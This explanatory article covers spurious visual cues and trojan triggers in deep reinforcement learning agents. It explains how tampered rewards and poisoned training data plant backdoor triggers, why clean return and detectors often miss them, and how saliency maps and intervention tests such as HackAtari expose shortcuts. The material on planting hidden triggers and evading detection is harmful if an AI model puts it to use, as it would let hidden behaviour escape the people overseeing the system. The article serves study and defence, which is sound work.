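# Spurious visual cues and trojan triggers in reinforcement learning agents

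## How an agent comes to depend on a visual cue, and how dependence is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a driving simulator or a robot's workspace. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often directly from images. These images usually contain details the task doesn't require, such as a scoreboard, a background or the colour of a wall. An agent can learn to rely on one of these details and then fail when it moves or disappears. Someone who tampers with training can also create such a dependence deliberately, by training the agent to behave differently when it sees a particular visual pattern. Researchers call the planted behaviour a trojan, or backdoor, and the pattern its trigger.

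### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is just a number. The policy, written π, is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it, usually with later rewards discounted:

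return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the size of the discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so quicker routes score slightly better.

Three further quantities describe how good a state or an action is. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy picks every action. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Many training algorithms raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

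The agent seldom sees the full state of its environment. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) write it as the tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and R gives the reward for an action in a state. Ω is the set of possible observations, O gives the probability of each observation given the last action and the state it led to, and γ is the discount factor.

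The problem starts because the reward in that tuple depends on states and actions, while the policy receives only observations. Nothing in the definition restricts the policy to observation features that are relevant to the reward.

### Cues, shortcuts, trojans and triggers

An observation can be split into two parts, X = (U, Z), where U stands for the features the task requires and Z for a cue it does not. A policy that depends on Z instead of U works only while the two are correlated. The notation comes from *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026), which studies robots that follow language instructions. Its setting also includes the instruction, T, and in the shortcuts it describes, the cue replaces the instruction while the robot still uses U.

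A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with reward or correct action in training but plays no causal role in the task. A shortcut is a policy's reliance on such a cue in place of the relevant feature. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes them, which is useful because the correlation is a property of the data, while the shortcut is a property of the trained model. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

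Whether a cue is spurious depends on the intended task. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts pictures of birds into land birds and water birds. Water in the background is spurious if the classifier is supposed to use the bird itself, but the background would be the relevant feature if the task were to sort birds by habitat.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where an agent earns reward by moving to the right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner. The timer advances as the character does, so it correlates with progress, and an agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training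 raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain was modest, and the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll past as the character runs and which the black rectangle did not cover.

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a policy by tampering with its training or its weights. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) provides the field's usual definition of a trigger, which is an attribute of the observation that makes the agent behave with an alternative goal. The paper sorts triggers by whether the pattern belongs to Ω, the set of observations the untampered environment can produce. A greyed-out corner in the Atari game *Boxing* is outside Ω because the game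 never draws one. Triggers inside Ω are called in-distribution, and an example is a cross of lava squares in a gridworld that already contains lava.

To use the grey corner, an attacker has to intercept the image between the camera and the network, whereas an in-distribution trigger needs only the right arrangement of objects in the scene. But the victim is somewhat more likely to discover an in-distribution trigger, since the arrangement can also occur by chance while the agent is being tested. The boundary between the two kinds of trigger is less sharp than the set notation suggests. Ashcraft and colleagues built one trigger from two moving obstacles that hold fixed positions around a robot. Any single frame of it could occur by chance, but the whole sequence almost certainly would not, and they leave open how to classify it.

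### Two doors and a lamp

A toy example shows why training doesn't rule out shortcuts. A prize is behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability. The agent opens one door and the episode ends, with a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise. A sliver of the prize, U, shows in the gap under its door. A lamp, Z, hangs over one of the doors, and in training it hangs over the prize door with probability q. The gap-follower policy opens the door with the sliver and always earns 1. The lamp-follower policy opens the door under the lamp and earns q on average.

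At q = 1, the door with the sliver is always the door under the lamp, so both policies earn a return of 1 in every episode. Their advantages are also identical. For an untrained policy that opens doors at random, V is 1/2, so the right door has an advantage of +1/2 and the wrong door −1/2, whichever cue is used to identify them. More episodes at q = 1 will not distinguish the two policies.

Something other than reward has to settle which feature the network uses. Take the simplest possible policy, with the left side coded as +1 and the right as −1, and let its preference for the left door be

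w_U·u + w_Z·k·z,

where u is the side of the sliver, z the side of the lamp, and k how much stronger the lamp is than the sliver as an input. Start both weights at zero and train by gradient ascent on expected return. Because u = z in every episode, each update moves w_Z by k times as much as w_U. The lamp's share of the preference, which is k·w_Z, therefore ends up k² times the sliver's. With a lamp three times as strong, it counts nine times as much, and once the two features disagree the policy opens the lamp's door.

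Real networks are more complicated than this, but the result agrees with the literature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats reliance on a feature as depending on both how well it predicts the answer and how available it is to the model, and cites earlier findings that networks prefer features with a linear relation to the answer. Song and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified linear control problem. An agent trained on a single level can do equally well with any split of its weight between relevant and irrelevant features. In the one-step version, gradient descent cannot remove the irrelevant part.

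Let q = 0.9. The lamp-follower then earns 0.9, losing a tenth of its return in the one episode in ten where lamp and sliver disagree. Training can correct this, provided it gets close enough to the optimum for a tenth to matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this condition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training situations in which a proxy goal and the true goal conflict. If α ≤ ε, then at least one accepted policy pursues the proxy goal wherever the two conflict.

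In the two-door example, α is 1 − q, so the lamp-follower is acceptable at q = 0.9 if training tolerates a shortfall of 0.1, and at q = 0.99 if it tolerates 0.01. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately don't address whether training will produce it, which depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm.

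Finally, if the lamp always hangs over the wrong door, the gap-follower still earns 1, but the lamp-follower earns 0, less than the 0.5 it would average by choosing at random.

### The same room with a trojan in it

Suppose that lamp is removed and someone tampers with training. In 1% of episodes, a blue lamp lights up on the wall between the doors and the tamperer swaps the rewards, for instance by writing the swap into the simulator, so that the empty room gives a reward of 1 and the prize gives 0. A gap-follower that ignores the blue lamp now averages a reward of 0.99 per episode. A policy that normally opens the door with the sliver, but opens the other door when the blue lamp is lit, averages 1.

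The trojaned policy is the best policy for the environment it trained in, because the cue does predict reward there. A policy can ignore an accidental cue without losing return, since the cue is redundant in training, but a policy that ignores a trigger loses return because tampered training rewards the response to it. Ashcraft and colleagues make the same point in terms of the environment's tuple. A tampered environment often has extra observations in Ω, and its S, P and O may differ as well, but in their experience a changed reward function R "seems to be mandatory".

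A developer who suspects that an agent has learned an ordinary shortcut, such as relying on a lamp, can move the lamp around in training until it predicts nothing. This remedy does not carry over to trojans. The developer may be the attacker, or may have trained in good faith on a simulator that someone else had altered, in which case better training on that simulator only teaches the trojan more thoroughly.

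However, a rare trigger also makes the trojan harder to learn. Suppose the policy already opens the sliver's door 99% of the time. Under blue light its value is then 0.01, and the other door has an advantage of 0.99, close to the largest possible. But blue light appears in only 1% of episodes, so the policy tries that door under blue light in only one episode in 10,000. Training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can also stop before the policy has learned the trojan at all, just as it could stop at the lamp-follower. This is probably part of why Ashcraft and Karra used far more than 1% poisoned data (data that carry the trigger). They report that training was often successful with 10% to 20%.

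*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still classifies triggers as spurious correlations, specifically ones that an adversary induces by distorting the data. The blue lamp fits this classification because it is spurious for the task the owner cares about, even though it is informative about the reward in training.

An attacker can also use a spurious cue as a trojan trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass, and that an outsider could exploit. For example, someone who finds out that an agent follows lamps could misdirect it by hanging a lamp over the wrong door.

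### Measuring dependence

Clean return is the average return over untampered episodes. Some papers instead report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Both measure how well the agent performs in normal conditions, so they are not much use for finding a trojan. The trojaned policy in the two-door room has a clean return of 1, the same as the honest gap-follower. Even a buyer who tested it for 100 episodes in the tampered simulator would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the blue lamp.

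The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It needs to be compared with the rate for a clean agent, which has no trojan. In one of Ashcraft and colleagues' gridworlds, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares and the planted behaviour is to step into it, poisoned agents scored 93% and clean agents scored 23% to 25%. The clean agents probably scored that high because the scoring counts normal behaviour as correct when the agent reaches the goal without the cross coming into view. In the two-door room, an agent that opens doors at random would have an attack success rate of 50%.

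The most direct check for a shortcut is an intervention test, which changes one feature of the scene, holds the rest fixed and records whether behaviour changes. If the lamp is moved to the other door and the prize stays where it is, an agent that follows the lamp switches doors every time, while an agent that follows the gap never does. Gerigk and colleagues run a version of this test that swaps cues between tasks. If training always paired task A with camera view A and task B with view B, the test pairs task A with view B and task B with view A.

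They then measure how often the robot completes the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempts the task that matches the view, which they call the shortcut rate. An episode cannot count as both, but it can count as neither, as when the robot fumbles. A low completion rate on the crossed pairs therefore does not establish a shortcut without the shortcut rate. Intervention tests are limited because someone has to think of the feature first, which is feasible for a lamp but much harder for a trigger that an attacker chose and kept secret.

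When a trigger is unknown, researchers build detectors, programs that examine an agent and score how likely it is to contain a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe how easily detectors go wrong, because a network that consistently makes the same error may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with the ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random trojaned agent above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three trojaned agents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The detector ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.89.

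ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks models, so it ignores how confident the detector is when it is wrong. Cross-entropy, another common measure, penalizes confident errors heavily, and lower is better. The two measures can disagree sharply. One detector in the TrojAI report, tested on malware classifiers, had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% probability of being trojaned.

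ROC-AUC also does not account for how common trojans are. If one agent in a hundred has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned agents but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, only about one in twelve of the agents it flags will be trojaned.

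## Hint pixels in Atari frames and what explanation methods reveal

Researchers can test a tool for finding shortcuts on agents whose shortcut they already know. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made such agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by printing the right answer on the screen. They used three Atari games: Pong, a table tennis game against a computer opponent; Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall; and Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of descending aliens.

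For every frame, Greydanus and colleagues took the action that a previously trained expert agent rated most probable and encoded it in "hint pixels" at the top of the image. Each possible action had its own pixel, and only the pixel for the expert's choice was lit. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's action from these frames. A control group trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

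Training stopped after 3 million frames. By then, every agent in both groups had a mean score at or above the human baseline, though the paper gives no scores for individual games. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The hinted agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels, while the control agent's map in Breakout, for example, highlighted the ball, paddle and bricks.

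### Making a saliency map by blurring

The method blurs one small patch of the frame at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. Let I be the current frame, which the agent receives as 80 × 80 grey pixels, and let A be a blurred copy of it. For a chosen point (i, j), the mask M is close to 1 at that point and fades to 0 over several pixels. The altered frame mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

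I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

This frame is blurred only around (i, j). If the ball is at that point, blurring it gives the network less information about where it is. Earlier frames are unchanged.

Before the network computes action probabilities, it produces one raw score per action, called a logit. The saliency of the point is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

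Suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 2, 0 and 1 on the original frame, and 1, 0 and 2 on the altered one. The saliency is then ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The researchers repeat this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the resulting 16 × 16 grid and lay it over the frame as a colour. A second map uses the network's estimate of the value V in place of the logits.

The formula's score does not always reflect how much a region affects the agent's actions. In the example, the blur switched the agent's preferred action from left to right. A blur that raised all three logits by 1 would score higher, at 1.5, without changing the action probabilities. Blurring also has no effect on an area of one plain colour, so if a network depended on the colour of a large wall, the map would show that dependence only near the wall's edges.

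Greydanus and colleagues tested the maps on 31 students, who watched videos of a hinted and a control Breakout agent and said which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 11 chose the control agent, 15 chose the hinted one and 5 could not tell. With the maps added, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the hinted one. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 still failed to pick the control agent even though the maps highlighted dots that have no role in Breakout.

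### What follows from copying an expert

The hinted agents were trained by supervised learning, and reward was used only to score them afterwards. The hint pixels therefore contained the training label, correct on every frame. In the two-door example, a lamp would always hang over the prize door, and a teacher would name the right door every time. An agent learning from reward would have no such label. It would have to try actions and discover that the ones matching the lit pixel tend to lead to reward, which in Breakout comes only when the ball reaches a brick.

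The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how readily reward produces shortcuts. It is better evidence that a saliency map can expose a cue that dominates a network's decisions. However, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. Greydanus and colleagues also report no test in which the hints were scrambled for an already trained agent, so their paper does not establish how far the hinted agents' scores would have fallen. A later section covers a hazard specific to copying, in which agents copied a drawing of the previous action on the frame.

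### Backgrounds and scoreboards in agents trained by reward

Song and colleagues provide the missing evidence from reward-trained agents. They write an observation as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the underlying state, such as the position of everything in the game, and θ is the level. The function f produces the features that work the same way on every level, such as the character, the monsters and the items. The function g_θ produces features that vary by level and don't help on other levels, such as backgrounds and textures, and h combines the two into one image. Crucially, g_θ also depends on s, as with the scrolling clouds in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, so on a familiar level a cloud can be as good a guide as the ground ahead.

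Song and colleagues trained the *Sonic* agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. They used the blurring method to make the saliency maps that highlighted the scoreboard and the background. One agent learned the training levels from the scoreboard alone, which shows that agents can learn this shortcut from reward. But neither that run nor the runs with the scoreboard blacked out measured how much the original agents relied on the scoreboard, because that would require changing the scoreboard shown to a trained agent. The saliency maps are the only evidence that the agents relied on the clouds and textures in *Sonic*.

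To study irrelevant features on their own, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only g_θ changes between levels. In a control problem with a linear policy, f outputs the state as 100 numbers, and g_θ outputs it again as 1,000 numbers, scrambled differently on each level. The scrambled copy contains the whole state, so a policy that uses it performs just as well within one level, but the same weights produce nonsense on a new level. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of scrambled inputs, so four times as many inputs would about double the gap.

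Song and colleagues also gave image networks the scrambled part alone, so the networks could do well only by memorizing. On the control problem, the smallest of three networks, with 600,000 weights, memorized 30 levels but not 50. The largest, with 823,000, could not memorize even 2. A bigger network is therefore not necessarily more prone to this kind of shortcut. They suggest that the larger network's extra residual blocks, in which connections skip over layers, steer training towards simpler solutions.

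Their results on CoinRun, a platform game, are harder to interpret. Sixteen network designs scored 9 or 10 points on 100 training levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. The layout of the levels changed along with the scenery, so irrelevant features can account for only part of the drop.

### Testing the claims people draw from saliency maps

Song and colleagues followed up a saliency map with an experiment, which was unusual. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) had further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps.

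Atrey and colleagues then ran their own intervention tests with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. After each change, the game draws the frame as usual. Blurring a patch of a frame, by contrast, creates an image the real game could never draw, and a network's output on such an image may not mean much. The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and computed three kinds of saliency map, including the kind that uses blurring.

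In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. These results count against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the test measured only saliency after the shift, not where the agent sent the ball. The maps may still have been accurate if the agent had learned about tunnels in only one place.

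The Amidar result bears more directly on shortcuts. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, perhaps because Amidar is deterministic and an agent can use the score to track its progress along a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because it died earlier. Yet the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score, but they didn't help predict which changes would reduce its reward most.

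A third explanation, that the agent playing Amidar had learned to watch for nearby enemies, failed when tested. It was based on saliency maps in which enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was about −0.3 for two of the five enemies, as expected, and weaker for the rest. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by intervention.

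Some of the trouble may come from how the saliency maps are made. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) randomized the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and recomputed the maps for 1,000 frames in each of four games. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. When the output layer was randomized, maps from the blurring method changed less than maps from a similar method that covers patches instead of blurring them. This is worrying because the output layer turns the network's features into preferences between actions.

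More recent work has been more successful by combining saliency maps with interventions from the start. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and averages over 50 frames to get each object's share of the total. In Breakout, the bricks' share was about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn action values from stored past play. It was about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents kept playing as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, where saliency was low, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Ordinary scores would not have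 predicted the failure of QR-DQN, which had reached about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues also trained Pong agents with a second ball that never affected the reward. This second ball kept some saliency to the end of training, and in trials where an agent could play only one of the two balls, the agent sometimes chose the second.

These successes depended on experts who measured the maps and then tested them, and people who only look at a map do much worse. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions. People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps,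 slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those were right. Saliency maps have also misled viewers about the Pong agents described in the next section, which follow the opponent's paddle.

This result doesn't contradict the student survey, because working out a goal is harder than noticing a patch of lit pixels. But it suggests that the students had an easy case, since the pixels were plainly not part of the game.

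### Frames altered to change the agent's action

A saliency map marks a region but doesn't show what change to it would matter. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a method that generates a new frame, called a counterfactual state, which is as close as possible to the real one but in which the agent should choose a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent is moving left and shooting in the real frame. In the generated frame, one alien is gone and the agent would move right.

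The method starts with a trained agent and leaves it unchanged. The agent's earlier layers turn a frame into a list of 256 numbers, z, and its last layer turns z into action probabilities. Olson and colleagues then train several more networks, including an encoder that compresses the frame into 16 numbers and a generator that redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.

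Without a further constraint, the generator would not use the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers would be enough to redraw the frame. A third network, the discriminator, learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. As a result, the encoder keeps the parts of the scene that carry little information about the action. The generator must fill in the rest from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

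To make an altered frame, the researchers pick a new action, a′, and search for a small change in z that makes it more likely. Searching among the raw values of z tends to produce unrealistic pictures, so they search in a compressed version, z_w, which another network has learned. The search minimizes

‖z_w − z_w⁰‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

where z_w⁰ is the starting point and π(a′) is the probability of the new action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The result gives a new set of action probabilities, which go into the generator together with the original 16 numbers.

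For their user study, Olson and colleagues trained a normal Space Invaders agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship because they had masked that part of the screen. The two scored almost the same. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched one video of each agent and said which was faulty. They then went through 20 explained frames, ten per agent, and answered again. Half of them saw generated frames as explanations, while the other half saw real frames, each chosen from 25 million as the closest match in which the agent had taken a different action.

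| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent after the videos | Picked it after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Of the people who saw generated frames, 60% also worked out that the agent was blind to its ship; none of them had done so from the videos. The real frames seem to have confused people, because the nearest match was often a very different scene. However, the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Everyone answered twice, so a second attempt alone might have helped, but the group that saw real frames did not improve.

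In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which Olson co-wrote, Huber, Demmler and colleagues point out that the task was fairly easy because the flawed agent's ship never moved in its altered frames, so a viewer only had to notice which object stayed put. They also found that the altered frames did not reliably change the agent's decision, since nothing in the generator's training directly required it. Their own method groups frames by the action the agent takes and trains a network to translate frames between groups, much as image software turns horses into zebras. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of this kind only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

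An agent that cannot see its ship also has a different fault from a hinted agent, because it lacks a feature it needs rather than using one it shouldn't. A good altered frame for a hinted agent would light a different hint pixel and leave the rest of the game unchanged, which would be hard to misread. The generator might not draw that pixel, however, because generative networks tend to lose small objects. Olson and colleagues had to adjust their training to keep even the bullets in Space Invaders.

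## Pong agents that track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of these agents do not reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, all of which a good player would watch.

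The opponent's paddle is a cue to the ball's position because the game moves it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle therefore follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 0.99. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will usually meet the ball, much as the lamp-follower usually finds the prize when q is close to 1. The paddle may also be easier for a network to use than the ball, because it is larger and the ball flickers on the screen.

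A Pong player who can see the opponent's paddle can aim away from it, so the paddle is a spurious cue only when an agent uses it to infer the ball's height. This makes the shortcut hard to spot on a saliency map, because the map would also highlight the paddle for an agent that aimed well.

The researchers found the shortcut through an agent they had built whose actions came from a readable decision tree. In one Pong position, the tree chose the action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers looked closely at how the opponent moves only after seeing this.

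### Freezing the opponent

A gentler test than hiding the opponent is to leave its paddle visible but stop the paddle's position from indicating the ball's height. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) made this possible with a set of modified Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the console's working memory while a game is running.

In HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant of Pong, the opponent stays still while the ball is heading towards the agent. At every step, HackAtari compares the ball's position with its previous one and, if the ball is heading towards the agent, resets the opponent to the height it had when it hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again. Building this variant required finding where the game stores the opponent's height. It appears in memory cells 21 and 50, but only changing cell 21 moves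 the paddle, because the game ignores any change to cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step.

A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. Agents trained with PPO on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 in the variant with the frozen opponent. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained on the variant from the start reached 18.1, so PPO can learn it. The few people who played both versions averaged −13.7 in the original and −12.2 in the variant, so even after a drop of almost 29 points, the agents were about as good as human novices.

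### Six algorithms, 17 games and 128 people

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 32 variants of 17 games. Most of the variants are simplifications. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variant stops all the cars. In *Frostbite*, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, one variant lines up the blocks and keeps them still. Other variants only change colours or move an object by a few pixels.

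The study covered six algorithms that learn from images: DQN and three relatives of it (MDQN, i-DQN and C51), PPO, and IMPALA, which adjusts the policy directly as PPO does. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and the researchers ran each one for 30 episodes per version without further training. To compare games with different scoring, they used the human-normalized score:

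(A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's score, R is the score from random play and H is the score of professional game testers, so a value of 1 means the agent matches the testers. In Pong, H is 14.6 and R is −20.6. PPO's score of 18 in the original game gives a value of 1.10, and its score of −15 against the frozen opponent gives 0.16. The researchers averaged across games with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

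All six algorithms had a lower average on the variants than on the original games. Their Pong scores were as follows:

| Player | Original Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

IMPALA was the exception in Pong, where its small drop was within measurement uncertainty. It scored 35 in Freeway with the cars stopped, while DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0. Its average over all the variants stayed above the professional testers' level, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

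Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than its algorithm, and they describe IMPALA's network as more complex than the others'. According to their appendix, however, the PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style network. If so, the network cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO lost 33 points in Pong.

Some of the tested agents receive a list of objects or a simplified picture of them instead of the full image. SCoBots, the agents with readable decision trees, had the smallest average drop of any type, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. In Pong, a PPO agent that saw the objects with the background masked out fell only from 18 to 12, even though the opponent's paddle was still in view. The cue was just as predictive for this agent as for the others, so the form of the input seems to affect whether an agent comes to depend on the cue.

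To check that the variants were no harder than the originals, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variant of it for 15 minutes. Average scores rose on the variants in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pacman*, where it changes the maze.

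The human results have some weaknesses. Everyone played the variant last, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The study asked people to identify the change, but the sample instructions for *Freeway* mention that all the cars are stopped, so it is unclear how many people knew about it in advance. In Pong, people's scores started so low that a gain of three points counts as a 55% improvement over random play.

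### Dependence on a cue or sensitivity to any change

A drop in score alone does not show that an agent learned a shortcut, because a network may fail on any image that differs from its training images, even if it was using the right features. Blüml and colleagues reply that people maintain their scores on these variants, so an agent that had learned the task properly should be able to as well.

This reply addresses the possibility that the variants are harder, but it doesn't identify what the agents were relying on. People have a lifetime of experience recognizing objects that change colour or position, while each agent has seen only one version of one game. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, but the agents could not.

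Variants that change only one visual feature are a better guide. In this table, each pair of numbers is the score before and after the change:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| *Breakout*: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | not tested |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
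| *Space Invaders*: shields move 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | not tested |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

The DQN and PPO agents played as well as before when all the bricks in *Breakout* turned red. (The DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues, described in the previous section, failed when the bricks changed colour, so agents trained with the same algorithm can differ.) Turning the paddle and ball red ruined both agents' play, but they may have been watching the ball all along and failed to recognize a red one, so this result does not show that they had been watching the wrong thing. The *Boxing* result is ambiguous in the same way, and people are a poor comparison there because they scored slightly below random play in both versions.

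The disagreement is partly about what "shortcut" means. Nearly all of these failures fit Geirhos and colleagues' broad definition, but most of the variants cannot show that an agent relied on a spurious cue.

Another problem is that some variants remove the agent's source of points. In *Kangaroo*, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo. Most agents score close to 0 on a variant without the monkeys. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on this variant from the start also scored 0, so a score of 0 on it is not evidence that an agent relies on a visual cue.

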